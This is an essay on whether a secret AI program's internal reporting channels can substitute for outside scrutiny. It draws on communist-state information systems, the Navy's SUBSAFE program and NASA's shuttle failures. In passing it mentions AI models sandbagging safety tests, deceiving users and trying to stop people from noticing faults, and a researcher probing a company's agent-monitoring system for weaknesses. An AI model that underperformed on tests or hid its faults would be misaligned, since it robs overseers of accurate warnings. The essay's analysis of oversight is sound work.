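# Whether internal channels can substitute for outside scrutiny of a secret AI program

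## What are internal channels and outside scrutiny, and what must a warning do?

A secret AI program is a state or company effort to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in which only a small group of insiders knows what the most capable systems can do. Its leaders decide how fast to go and when to stop, but engineers and testers several levels below them are usually the first to see a danger. Because outsiders cannot look in, the leaders depend on their own organisation for information, through confidential reports, inspectors or security staff. Journalists, university scientists, courts and legislators also watch most other hazardous technologies. The dispute over whether leaders can do without such outside scrutiny is much older than AI. Soviet and Chinese leaders relied on confidential reporting for decades, as did the secret weapons programs of democracies.

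### Who might run a secret program

A state is the most obvious candidate to run a secret AI program. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a paper on how to police limits on AI research, lists covert state projects first among the possible violators. It describes a government with good security, perhaps hidden data centres, and a program that foreign inspectors may not even suspect. It calls this a "secret Manhattan Project for ASI", after the American wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, where ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. State-run development also has open advocates. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a program modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive work. In *Safety Features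 for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) assumes such a project and works out what internal alarms it would need.

A company can end up in the same position without deciding to. Developers use their strongest models inside the firm before they sell them, a practice known as internal deployment. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before the public launch. It also reports that Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. By November 2026 both companies held unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI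 models are too unsafe*.

Definitions of internal deployment differ. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) limits the term to systems available exclusively to the developing organisation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also includes models that customers can use but that the developer has put to sensitive work internally, such as generating training data or testing other models. The wider definition is more useful because a public model can run inside the firm without its usual safeguards and with access to the firm's own code, and outsiders who test the public version learn little about that. Internal deployment here therefore means a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, whether or not it ever releases the model. Not all internal deployment amounts to a secret program.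 It ranges from a few weeks of testing before an announced launch to a handful of staff using a model for a year to build its successor.

A company and a state can also share the secret. The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* describes how a few dozen people might judge whether the newest systems are trustworthy, in reports that only the company's leaders and some chosen officials in the executive branch would read. According to the essay, company leaders would have a reason to tell the White House about the program, because a president who already knew about it would treat a later whistleblower as a traitor. This is a forecast by critics of secrecy and doesn't describe an existing program. A milder form of shared secrecy does exist. Under a voluntary framework that the White House completed in August 2026, the US government gets a 30-day preview of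 the most advanced models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the tests and thresholds were classified and that the framework itself was unclassified but not public.

Some reasons for secrecy are good, such as preventing theft. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine its behaviour, has the model. Other reasons are less good, such as leaders' fear of a public backlash or of being shut down. The Manhattan Project hid from Congress partly because its leaders thought Congress might cut off the money. As the AI Futures Project points out, the project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

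### Internal channels, outside scrutiny and the ground between

An internal channel is any route by which a warning reaches leaders without leaving the organisation or the state. The ordinary one is line reporting, in which a tester tells a team head that a model has begun to deceive its users, and the team head tells the director. Hastings-Woodhouse would make such reports compulsory at regular intervals, whenever computing power grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability from a list of dangerous ones. Inspectors check for themselves, as when an internal audit team finds out whether a laboratory ran the safety tests it reported. Security services watch people and networks covertly, and communist states have used theirs to find out what citizens resent.

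Classified journalism is another internal channel. In China, some journalists also write for officials alone. The political scientist Martin Dimitrov told Marquis, in *Martin Dimitrov on 'Dictatorship and Information'*, that these internal reference reports (*neican*) draw on social media and traditional reporting, and that some reach the top leadership. Hotlines and dissent channels let an employee bypass an unwilling boss. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US agency that licenses reactors, an employee who believes a plant is unsafe can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel of three then reviews it, ideally technical specialists from outside that employee's chain of command.

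Outside scrutiny is examination by people whose careers the program's leaders do not control. For example, a university scientist can test a chatbot and publish its failures, or a reporter can interview worried employees. A judge can order a company to hand over its test records, a legislative committee can hold a hearing and withhold a budget, and foreign experts can visit a laboratory under a treaty. Any product on the market automatically attracts some of this attention. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny among the signals available about a released model. A model used only inside the firm produces none of these signals, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site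 with live access to monitoring data.

Internal channels are defined by the path a warning takes, and outside scrutiny by whether the examiner's livelihood depends on the program, so one person can meet both definitions. A cleared outsider, for example, has access to secrets under a duty of confidence, but his or her pay and career do not depend on the program. David Rein, who works for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, came close to this role when he spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that he found several new weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI have also let the British and American governments' AI testing institutes try to break non-public versions of their safeguards.

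Whether a channel is internal also depends on whose leaders are in question. An American nuclear inspector is an outsider to the power company. In a country where one minister runs both the reactors and the inspectorate, the same inspector would be part of an internal channel. Government AI testers would also become part of an internal channel if their government became a partner in the program they were testing.

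### The four stages of a warning

A warning helps only if someone notices the danger and reports it, and the people in charge believe the report and act on it. A channel can fail at any of these stages, and the remedy depends on which one fails.

Suppose a model in training has learned to score below its real ability on safety tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The testers may record a reassuring result. If an engineer does become suspicious, the warning still has to get past managers with deadlines to meet. Soviet specialists knew of flaws in the type of reactor at Chernobyl years before the 1986 explosion. If the warning reaches the director, he or she has to weigh a worrying memo from a stranger against calmer ones from familiar colleagues. Even a director who believes the engineer still has to decide to halt an expensive training run, perhaps while a rival catches up.

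Outsiders tend to blame leaders for the last two stages, perhaps too quickly. King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) summarises work by Christoph Meyer and colleagues on warnings of war, which governments receive from diplomats and intelligence analysts inside and from foreign correspondents and aid organisations outside. Warnings vary greatly in how persuasive they are, partly because of the relation between source and recipient, and leaders often struggle to know whom to believe. Meyer therefore disputes the usual account, in which good warnings are plentiful and leaders lack the will to heed them. *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (George and Holl, 1997) belongs to a separate literature on the step from belief to action.

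Sorting failures by stage also shows how little fixing one stage may achieve. In 1959 the US government set up CRITIC, a system that sends urgent intelligence to the president ahead of all other traffic. In its first year it cut the delivery time for critical intelligence from nine and a half hours to less than one, according to a declassified CIA report that Hastings-Woodhouse cites. This improved the second stage but not the others, because faster delivery doesn't help when nobody has noticed the danger. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly distinguishes dissent channels that only report, which leaders are free to ignore, from those that must resolve the dispute. Hastings-Woodhouse would also let any member of the technical staff halt a training run in an emergency before leaders believed the warning, with senior approval needed only to prolong the halt.

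A channel can look sound at every stage and still perform badly overall. Suppose each of its four stages works nine times in ten and failures are independent. All four then succeed only about 66 times in 100 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Real failures are probably not independent, because an organisation that punishes people for passing on bad news also teaches them not to look for it.

### The dictator's dilemma

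The best-known account of why the second stage fails comes from the study of autocracy. The more a ruler frightens his subjects, the less they tell him what they think, and the less he knows about the threats he faces. Ronald Wintrobe set out this problem in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a chapter of his book *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The chapter quotes a Roman example in which Greek cities sent the emperor Nero every available prize for lyre playing, and he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. The Romanian leader Nicolae Ceauşescu made the same mistake in December 1989, when he stepped onto a balcony expecting cheers from a crowd that his own officials had assembled. The crowd jeered him instead, and he was dead within four days.

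Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, who retell the Ceauşescu story, turned the argument into a model. Let *p* be the chance, before any news comes in, that the ruler is popular. A popular ruler always sees signs of support. An unpopular one sees them with probability *q*, and *q* rises with repression because frightened people pretend. After seeing support, the ruler should put the chance that he really is popular at

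*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

If *p* is one half and only one unpopular ruler in ten sees false support, good news raises a ruler's confidence that he is popular to 91%. If nine in ten do, it raises his confidence to only 53%, so he has learned almost nothing. He must then risk one of two mistakes. He can call out the security forces against a threat that may not exist (an error of commission), or leave them in barracks and risk overthrow (an error of omission). Where repression is light, he doesn't face this dilemma because praise is mostly sincere.

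Only part of this carries over to an AI program. In the model, the threat depends partly on what the opposition believes about the ruler, whereas a flaw in an AI system exists whatever anyone believes. But the formula works just as well if *p* is the chance that a system is safe and *q* the chance that an unsafe one gets a clean report. The two errors are then halting a safe system and fatally continuing with an unsafe one. *q* rises wherever people expect to be punished for reporting bad news. The punishment need not involve secret police, since losing a promotion or a place on the project may be enough. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that most US agencies with dissent channels formally forbid retaliation, but that fear of it has often kept employees from using them. Several employees of leading AI companies told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the safety risks were. That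 is how the dilemma would look to employees, though anonymous complaints cannot establish what the executives actually knew.

Dimitrov argues that communist regimes mitigated the dilemma, and perhaps solved it, through the party, the secret police and the classified press. He points out that these regimes lasted a long time, on average, for autocracies.

### Substitution, and what would count as adequate

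The disputed claim is that internal channels can substitute for outside scrutiny, so that leaders with good channels lose no important early warning by shutting outsiders out. Hardly anyone doubts that internal channels are useful. Even a program open to every scientist would need them, because insiders work with the models first. A list of internal warnings that got through does not show that these channels can replace outside scrutiny. Testing that claim requires looking at dangers that outsiders caught, or would have caught, and asking whether insiders would also have caught them in time. Rein's three weeks at Anthropic are weak evidence against substitution, because he found holes that the company's staff had left open. However, the staff might have found the same holes a month later, and he examined only part of the system.

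How reliable an internal channel must be depends on whether people can recover when it misses a problem. Rocket engineers can lose a vehicle, study the wreck and fly again. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that developers could learn this way about AI systems more powerful than people, because losing control of them would be irreversible. The AI Futures Project worries most about failures in which the system tries to stop anyone from noticing and fixing the fault. It argues that one such failure could be catastrophic once systems are more capable than people and have wide access.

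Under those conditions, a channel should be judged by its chance of catching every serious danger, not by its average success rate. A channel that catches 95% of serious dangers has about a 36% chance of catching all of 20 independent ones. To have a 99% chance, it could miss no more than about one in 2,000. Timing matters as much, because a correct warning that leaders act on a day after the point of no return counts as a miss. False alarms matter as much too, because leaders who have stopped work for nothing several times will believe the next warning less readily. An adequate channel gets leaders to act on true warnings before the harm becomes permanent, misses almost no serious dangers, and raises few enough false alarms that people keep listening.

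Nuclear regulators quantify "almost none" by requiring a reactor design to show that fewer than one large core meltdown is expected every 10,000 years. Nobody can yet calculate such a figure for an advanced AI system. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe to use, is not yet possible for models much beyond those of 2025. Nobody has measured how often outside scrutiny misses dangers, either. Internal channels could therefore match outside scrutiny and still be inadequate, if both would miss the same danger.

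## Why might a leader's own reports and inspectors be enough?

Leaders of a secret program have a better reason than anyone outside it to want the truth. The minister or chief executive in charge may lose everything if a dangerous flaw goes unnoticed, while a reporter who misses it loses only a story. Their staff also have access to information that outsiders can hardly match. An engineer who trains a model sees the test results the same day, knows which tests the team skipped and can run a new one that afternoon. On this view, the remaining task is to build channels that carry what the staff know to the leaders.

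A leader who wants to survive has a real motive to hear about threats to himself, but he may learn about those in great detail while hearing little about dangers to other people. He may also fear a rival more than an accident. An AI system that escaped control would presumably endanger its makers too, which brings his interests closer to other people's, but only if he already believes this could happen.

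### What communist leaders knew about their people

Dimitrov (2023), in *Dictatorship and information*, used files that officials wrote for one another to argue that a closed government can keep itself well informed. He compared China with Bulgaria, whose archives opened after its communist regime collapsed between 1989 and 1991. Neither country had Soviet troops on its soil. He told Marquis that such troops protected regimes that misjudged their own people, so leaders without them had a greater need for accurate information.

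In China and Bulgaria, the party, state security and the classified press each reported on the public mood, and the party also received what the other two collected. Bulgaria's counterpart to China's internal reference reports was a series of secret and top-secret bulletins from the state news agency.

Dimitrov treats this overlap as a remedy for what economists call agency problems, which arise when a subordinate's interests differ from the boss's. A provincial party secretary who hides a strike risks having both a secret policeman and a journalist report it. If each of the three channels misses one serious grievance in five, and their misses are unrelated, only one grievance in 125 will escape all three. But if all three sets of officials fear the same minister, they will tend to miss the same grievances, and the third report will add little to the first.

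Few other organisations have three such channels. Dimitrov told Marquis that every autocracy has a secret police but only communist states have internal journalism, and that ruling parties elsewhere are smaller and reach less deeply into society. An AI company has line managers and a security department, which usually looks for leaks rather than flaws in the models.

Secrecy may improve the reports. An official writing only for a superior does not have to protect the government's public image and can admit that people are angry. Dimitrov found that officials were strikingly honest about how hard it was to measure discontent, because they expected no outsider ever to read the files. One of his interviewees had worked at a Bulgarian polling centre whose surveys found 90 to 92% agreement with official policy. According to CACR's *Martin K. Dimitrov on China's Regime Resilience in Comparative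 Perspective* (2023), an interview by a China research group, the pollsters told the leadership that the figures could not be true, and the leadership already knew it. Communist insiders paid more attention to signs of opposition than to declared support, which they assumed fear had inflated.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the dictator's dilemma, in which flattery always fools the ruler. It is weaker evidence that insiders report everything, because officials risk much less by telling a superior that the public is unhappy than by admitting that their own department has failed. Historians can judge how frank the reports in an archive were, but not how many others officials were afraid to write.

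### Information that people volunteer

Dimitrov distinguishes between information that a regime extracts, as through surveillance, and information that people offer, as in complaints. The weakness of surveillance, he told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2023), is that people often suspect they are being watched and pretend to be loyal. But a citizen who writes to the authorities for a flat, a job or unpaid wages has no reason to lie about wanting it, and officials can learn from thousands of such letters where discontent is growing.

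Regimes tried many other sources. Dimitrov lists 14 mechanisms for assessing discontent, including the systematic collection of jokes in East Germany and a single Bulgarian report on people's dreams. Rumours and jokes were of little use because officials could not tell whether a man who repeated a joke about the leader was an enemy or just found it funny. China has the same problem with its cameras, which record what people do but not what they intend, so the police still rely on human informants to interpret the footage. Any regime can set up surveillance, but *Dictatorship and Information* finds that only some persuade people to volunteer information, and that governments need this information to act before discontent breaks out.

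Dimitrov expected the number of complaints to rise as Eastern Europe's regimes approached collapse, but it fell. Officials at the time understood why. According to CACR, a regional administrator in Bulgaria who noticed that complaints had become rare said that either the government had solved everyone's problems or people no longer trusted it. Xi Zhongxun, a senior Chinese official and the father of Xi Jinping, also believed that more complaints meant more trust. People who had given up on complaining protested in the streets instead.

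A program director could use the same sign. If engineers file fewer safety reports this year than last, the systems may have become safer or the engineers may have stopped believing that reports do any good, and the director has to find out which. The director would find it harder to get complaints as honest as the citizens'. Citizens who write to ask for a flat have reason to be truthful because they hope to get one. Engineers who report a flaw are asking for a delay that may lose the whole team its bonus or its lead over a rival, so they have reason to stay silent unless the program rewards people for speaking up.

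### Knowing and still falling

Bulgaria's leader, Todor Zhivkov, had the kind of information that the theory predicts a leader will have. According to Matovski's (2024) book review, *Martin K. Dimitrov. Dictatorship and Information*, Zhivkov was very well informed about popular discontent and knew of a plot in the Politburo, the party's top committee, to remove him. Dimitrov argues that he still fell because the economy had become too weak to buy people off and people were no longer afraid enough for arresting a few opponents to work. The government therefore could not act on what it knew.

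That history supports the claim that internal channels can inform a ruler, but it undermines one argument for that claim. Dimitrov points to the long life of communist regimes as a sign that they solved their information problem. Yet East Germany and Bulgaria collapsed despite their more proficient surveillance, while China survived with what Matovski calls a less sophisticated police state. As Matovski reads it, the central idea of Dimitrov's book is that these regimes lasted as long as they delivered the welfare that people expected. If so, their longevity is weak evidence of the quality of their reports.

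The Bulgarian plotters found the courage to move against Zhivkov only after reading the security services' reports on growing unrest. A leader who concludes that accurate bad news can strengthen his enemies will show alarming reports to fewer people, which leaves fewer who might insist on a response. The head of an AI program has a similar reason to restrict a frightening test result, since employees who read it may resign or call a newspaper.

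The channels also gave leaders too little information about ethnic minorities. Neither Bulgaria nor China recruited enough informants among them, and they seldom complained to the authorities. Matovski notes that minorities were always the first to rebel. Both governments resorted to repression and forced assimilation. A channel that works well on average can therefore fail where trouble starts, which matters a great deal if leaders must not miss a single serious danger.

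China's zero-COVID policy, which had kept whole cities under lockdown, is a more recent case in which leaders may have known of a problem without acting on it. Protests against the policy spread across the country in late 2022, and the government dropped it soon afterwards. Dimitrov told Marquis that officials already knew how unpopular the policy was and that the protests gave them a pretext to end it. He concedes that nobody can prove the link. If he is right, internal reports had informed the leadership, but it changed course only after public protests that it had tried to prevent.

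All of this evidence concerns what people think of their government, and a technical hazard differs from a grievance in two ways. First, millions of people feel a grievance and can describe it without training, but perhaps five engineers understand a flaw in a control system, and they may all report to the same manager. Second, people know when they are aggrieved, but an unfamiliar machine may have a fault that nobody has noticed yet, which neither informants nor complaints can reveal.

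### Getting round subordinates who lie

In China, each level of local government reports its achievements to the level above, and officials whose promotion depends on the figures have a reason to inflate them. *Bypass the Lying Mouths (2016)*, an article in *The China Quarterly*, describes the party's response as a set of bypassing strategies. The authority that needs a true figure goes directly to the raw data, so officials at the levels in between have no chance to alter it.

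A leader can also send inspection teams to check on officials in person. During Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign, the central government sent small, powerful teams to the headquarters of lower governments to hold corrupt officials to account, according to La Vie des idées (2016). Petitions are another route, because a villager can write to an office above the one that wronged him. In March 2023 the government put its national petitions bureau directly under the State Council, China's cabinet.

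In principle, bypassing suits an AI program fairly well. A director can demand the complete logs of a safety test as well as the team's summary, or send an inspector to rerun it. But *Bypass the Lying Mouths* accepts that the method cannot guarantee the quality of certain kinds of data, and expects it to improve only key information, and only over the long term. Raw data also include only what somebody thought to record. A director with every log may still not learn that the test measured the wrong thing unless a tester chooses to say so. Petitions do not always reach the top either. Leaked emails from one Chinese prefecture show that officials there systematically hid from their superiors citizens' reports of wrongdoing by lower-level officials.

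One of these channels, petitioning, seems to have weakened under Xi. Dimitrov told Marquis in 2023 that the petitioning rate was still falling, even though more than half of petitions in most provinces now arrive online, which should make complaining easier. He blamed the government's low responsiveness. By the reasoning of Xi's father, this decline is bad for the party.

Internal reference reports may also have become less candid, but this is harder to establish. Dimitrov's Chinese evidence ends in 2019, seven years after Xi took over the party, and by 2023 he had not tried to return to the archives, some of which had become harder to enter. The fall in petitions concerns ordinary citizens who expect no answer. Journalists who write for officials have different hopes and fears, so they could have become more or less frank over the same years.

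### What openness gives away

Leaders also have a reason to prefer internal channels even where outside scrutiny would inform them just as well, because the public doesn't see classified reports. Dimitrov compares the party's channels with competitive elections, tolerated protests and a freer press, which other scholars have proposed as solutions to the dictator's dilemma. A ruler can learn from any of these how unpopular he is, but so can the public, and people who learn that millions share their anger can organise.

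Disclosing details of an AI program could help rivals and thieves. If a laboratory announces that its model has learned to break into power grids, competitors learn that such a model is possible and may guess how to build one. A detailed description of the test could help a criminal repeat the attack. Each outside examiner is also another person a foreign intelligence service could bribe or hack, and leaked model weights cannot be recalled. Secrecy may also protect candour, because staff will write blander memos if they expect them to appear in a newspaper. These arguments are serious, and most advocates of outside scrutiny would not want a laboratory to publish its weights or instructions for attacks.

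The reasons for secrecy justify less of it than leaders tend to claim. A program can disclose a failure without disclosing the design. An American admiral told Congress in open testimony how many pipe joints had probably been defective on a lost submarine and how the flooding had probably spread, although submarine design remained among the Navy's best-guarded secrets. The Navy also let NASA study its safety system at length. NASA's *NNBE Progress Report 2* (2003) records that a NASA team examined the submarine safety program in the second half of 2002 and then moved on to the Navy's reactor program.

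Secrecy rules still tend to spread from designs to failures. In February 2024 China amended its secrecy law to protect "work secrets", meaning information that is not a state secret but would have an adverse impact if leaked. According to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Governance* (2024), separate rules were to govern work secrets. A definition that broad could cover an embarrassing accident report as well as a blueprint.

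### The Navy's inspectors

The best evidence for internal channels in a secret technical program comes from the US Navy. On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher*, the first of a new class, sank during a deep test dive off the coast of New England, killing all 129 people aboard. The exact cause is unknown, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gives the Navy's best reconstruction, in which a pipe joint failed and seawater flooded the engine room, where the crew could not reach the equipment to stop it. Spray short-circuited the electrical systems, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air pipes probably froze and blocked them.

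The Navy already had part of the warning in its own records. *Thresher* had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to the full pressure of the sea. During the submarine's last stay in the shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the condition that the tests didn't delay the ship. Fourteen per cent were below standard. At that rate, more than 400 of the submarine's joints may have been substandard when the Navy sent it to sea.

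Within two months the Navy created the Submarine Safety Program, known as SUBSAFE. It covers only keeping water out of the submarine and making sure the crew can bring it back to the surface if water does get in. Other programs cover weapons, fires and the reactor. Every piece of design, materials, fabrication and testing work within SUBSAFE's scope must leave what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as a weld record or a pressure test result, signed by the person responsible. Without that evidence the Navy will not certify the submarine, however well the work was done. The builders therefore have to show that a submarine is safe, rather than an inspector having to prove that a suspected problem is dangerous.

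Inspectors carry out two kinds of audit. In a certification audit, they check a sample of one submarine's records and installed equipment when it leaves construction or a major overhaul. In a functional audit, they check whether an organisation, such as a shipyard, a contractor or the Navy's own headquarters, has sound procedures and follows them. The shipyards and the fleet must also audit themselves.

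The audits matter because three offices must agree afterwards, and none of them commands the others. A program manager answers for cost and schedule, a technical authority sets the engineering requirements and alone can waive them, and a safety office runs the audits. The program manager presents the evidence to a senior certifying official with the other two present. Any of the three can stop the process until someone resolves the problem, and the official must hear dissenting opinions before approving even a trial at sea. A second review follows the trial.

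According to Sullivan, the Navy lost sixteen submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It has lost one since, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Orzalli, a retired admiral who chaired the program's oversight committee, wrote that the Navy lost no certified submarine in SUBSAFE's first 50 years. At the old rate, it would have lost about 17 submarines by then. Luck cannot explain such a difference, but it is less clear how much of it is due to the inspectors, because submarines and their crews' training also changed a great deal over those decades.

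Naval Reactors, a separate organisation, is responsible for the nuclear power plants on American warships, from design to disposal. Its director serves for at least eight years, longer than most of the politicians he reports to. Bowman (2000), in *Statement of Admiral Frank L. Bowman*, told the Senate that as director he had direct access to both the Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy, so no single superior could block a warning. By 2003 the Navy's reactors had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident.

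That is an outstanding record, but even half a century of success at sea is too short to show, by counting accidents alone, that the reactors meet the civilian limit of one large meltdown in 10,000 reactor-years. When an event has not happened in *n* trials, statisticians put the highest plausible rate, at 95% confidence, at roughly 3/*n*. For 5,500 reactor-years, this gives about one accident in 1,800 reactor-years, well above the civilian limit.

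### The comparison with NASA

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck the wing at launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam. It held up the Navy's two programs as models, singling out their separation of technical and funding authority from program management. Managers have to care about cost and schedule, so somebody else should be responsible for the safety requirements and decide on waivers.

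The Board also admired how Naval Reactors handled disagreement. Naval Reactors' leaders asked for bad news and minority opinions, and when nobody dissented, they held management responsible for examining the decision critically. Since 1996, Naval Reactors had also taught more than 5,000 of its people about NASA's loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

NASA had internal channels too. It ran an anonymous safety reporting system, and officials told the Board that any employee could halt an operation at the first hint of trouble. The Board found that this was not true in practice. Safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their funding from the programs they were supposed to oversee. During *Columbia*'s last flight, engineers could not get program managers to authorise pictures of the damaged shuttle. The managers had decided that the foam strike was a maintenance matter before anyone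 had finished analysing it.

NASA was much more open than the secret program, yet the secret program, whose inspectors could stop work, did better. Reporters watched NASA's launches, and Congress had given it an independent safety panel after three astronauts died in a fire in 1967. The panel reviewed a major outsourcing of shuttle work in 1996 and wrongly concluded that it had created no unacceptable risks. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, correctly warned that NASA lacked an independent and effective safety organisation. It suggested central funding, but NASA was not obliged to act on the warning and still had not introduced such funding thirteen years later.

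The Board's third model was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks rockets for the US Air Force and is free of schedule and cost pressures. Launches it checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial rockets. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the checking. The corporation is also less of an insider than a Navy auditor, so its success supports independence more than it supports keeping everything in-house.

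### How far the Navy's success carries

SUBSAFE developed partly under outside scrutiny. The Navy testified about *Thresher* before a committee of Congress in 1963 and 1964, where an admiral announced the system of audits. The Navy also had a wreck, a court of inquiry with 166 findings of fact, and time to limit how deep its other submarines could dive while it learned what had gone wrong. Its internal inspections became excellent after the failure they should have prevented. If people cannot recover from the first serious accident with an advanced AI system, they will not be able to use its lessons to build a better inspection program.

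The inspectors also did not stay rigorous entirely on their own. In 1984 the Navy ordered a review of SUBSAFE, and the following year it made the safety office independent. The auditors soon found discrepancies. Sullivan told Congress that past success had made people unacceptably complacent, and that they had begun to treat firm requirements as goals. Insiders started this review and deserve credit for it, but he added that the loss of *Challenger* in January 1986 gave it impetus. The Navy could study that disaster because *Challenger* belonged to a public program and investigators had published what went wrong, and this helped the Navy repair its own secret program. If every hazardous program were closed, inspectors would have fewer published failures to learn from.

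A good reputation can weaken scrutiny. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, reviewed its own safety practices after the *Columbia* shuttle disaster. It left Naval Reactors out of the review because that office already had a recognised and strong safety program (NNSA 2004). One of the review's ten lessons was that managers must guard against being conditioned by success.

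Many submarine designers and senior managers go to sea on the first trials, which gives them a strong reason to ask about the joints. Seventeen of the people who died on *Thresher* were civilians. An AI program could easily give its own designers and managers a similar personal stake in safety. It could also copy the Navy's three independent offices, its safety budget that program managers cannot cut, and its rule that missing evidence means no approval.

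SUBSAFE's standard is much harder to copy. Engineers understood steel, brazing and water pressure well before 1963, and a SUBSAFE auditor can check whether a joint meets a written specification. Inspectors have no agreed way to measure whether an advanced AI system will deceive its operators next month. Even with full power to stop the work, they would have to decide when to use it without such a measurement.

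## Why does bad news get lost on its way up?

Navy auditors can ask to see a signed weld record, but a warning about a new kind of machine more often starts as one engineer's judgement. It reaches the leaders only if everyone who handles it has a reason to pass it on. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of those reasons. In these models, nobody is foolish or wicked. Each person acts in their own interest, given what the others are likely to do, and much of the information is still lost. *Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997) opens with the film producer Samuel Goldwyn, who after a string of flops told his staff to explain exactly what was wrong with him and his studio, even if it meant losing their jobs.

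The models show which incentives cause information to be lost and what a remedy would have to change, but they don't measure how much any real organisation loses. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), a researcher who co-wrote an early paper on dictators and their advisers called it a "toy model", one that gives a rough idea but is often impractical for precise forecasts.

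### Vague reports

Information can disappear even when an adviser and a leader want almost the same thing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed adviser whose report guides a leader's decision. The leader cannot check the report, and the adviser faces no penalty for lying. If the two disagree about the best decision, the adviser will in effect reveal only the range in which the truth lies.

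Suppose an engineer knows how dangerous a system is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the director beforehand thinks every value equally likely. The director wants precautions to match the danger, but the engineer wants to finish on time and always prefers precautions ten points lower. If the director believed exact figures, the engineer would report 60 when the truth was 70. The director would learn to add ten, the engineer would lower the figure further, and exact figures would soon mean nothing. At best, two reports remain believable: "below 70" and "above 70". The director responds with precautions of 35 and 85, the midpoints of the two ranges. An engineer who sees a danger of exactly 70 would like precautions of 60, which is 25 points from either response, and so has no reason to prefer one report over the other.

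The reassuring report covers a much wider range than the alarming one because the director knows that the engineer has a motive to reassure. The engineer therefore gives the same report for a danger of 5 as for a danger of 65. At 65, the director sets precautions 20 points lower than even the engineer would like, so the vagueness hurts both of them. Closer interests would allow more precise reports. If their interests differed by only two points, the engineer could credibly distinguish five ranges of danger, whereas with a difference of 25 points or more, the director would learn nothing. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof and supplied a correct one in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, so the theorem stands.

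### Agreeing with the boss

Leaders often cannot tell for years whether a report was right, so they judge it by their own opinion. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that this kind of subjective evaluation gives workers a reason to conform to the supervisor's opinion. A firm wants its analysts to work hard but cannot see their effort. It therefore rewards findings that agree with what the manager has learned separately, because a careful analyst will agree with a well-informed manager more often than a careless one will. An analyst who can guess the manager's view then moves the report towards it, and the manager may mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. According to Prendergast, a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest.

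Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, found a related bias in advisers who agree with their leader about the merits of every project but see less value in doing none of them. They recommend projects that will look good to the leader, even when both sides would be better off with another one. In an AI program, doing none of them means building nothing for now. A research team might recommend a familiar design over a safer but stranger one, for fear that the director would pause the program if they proposed the stranger one.

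### Loyal advisers

A leader also chooses who advises him. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2023) models a ruler who appoints a lieutenant to tell him when his rule is in danger. A well-informed lieutenant is more useful, but he also knows when a betrayal would succeed.

Suppose the lieutenant sees signs of danger and puts the chance that they are real at *P*. If he reports them, the ruler defends himself and the lieutenant earns his wage *w*. If he falsely reassures the ruler, he receives a reward *R* from the new regime should the ruler fall and a punishment *π* should the ruler survive. He therefore betrays the ruler when

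*PR* − (1 − *P*)*π* > *w*.

An expert who is certain that a threat is real will betray the ruler for any reward larger than his wage. A lieutenant who cannot tell real threats from imaginary ones knows only the overall odds that a threat is real, say 20%. If his wage and the punishment for a failed betrayal are both worth 1, he will stay loyal unless the reward is above 9. A frightened ruler therefore has good reason to appoint him, even though it means building costly defences against threats that do not exist.

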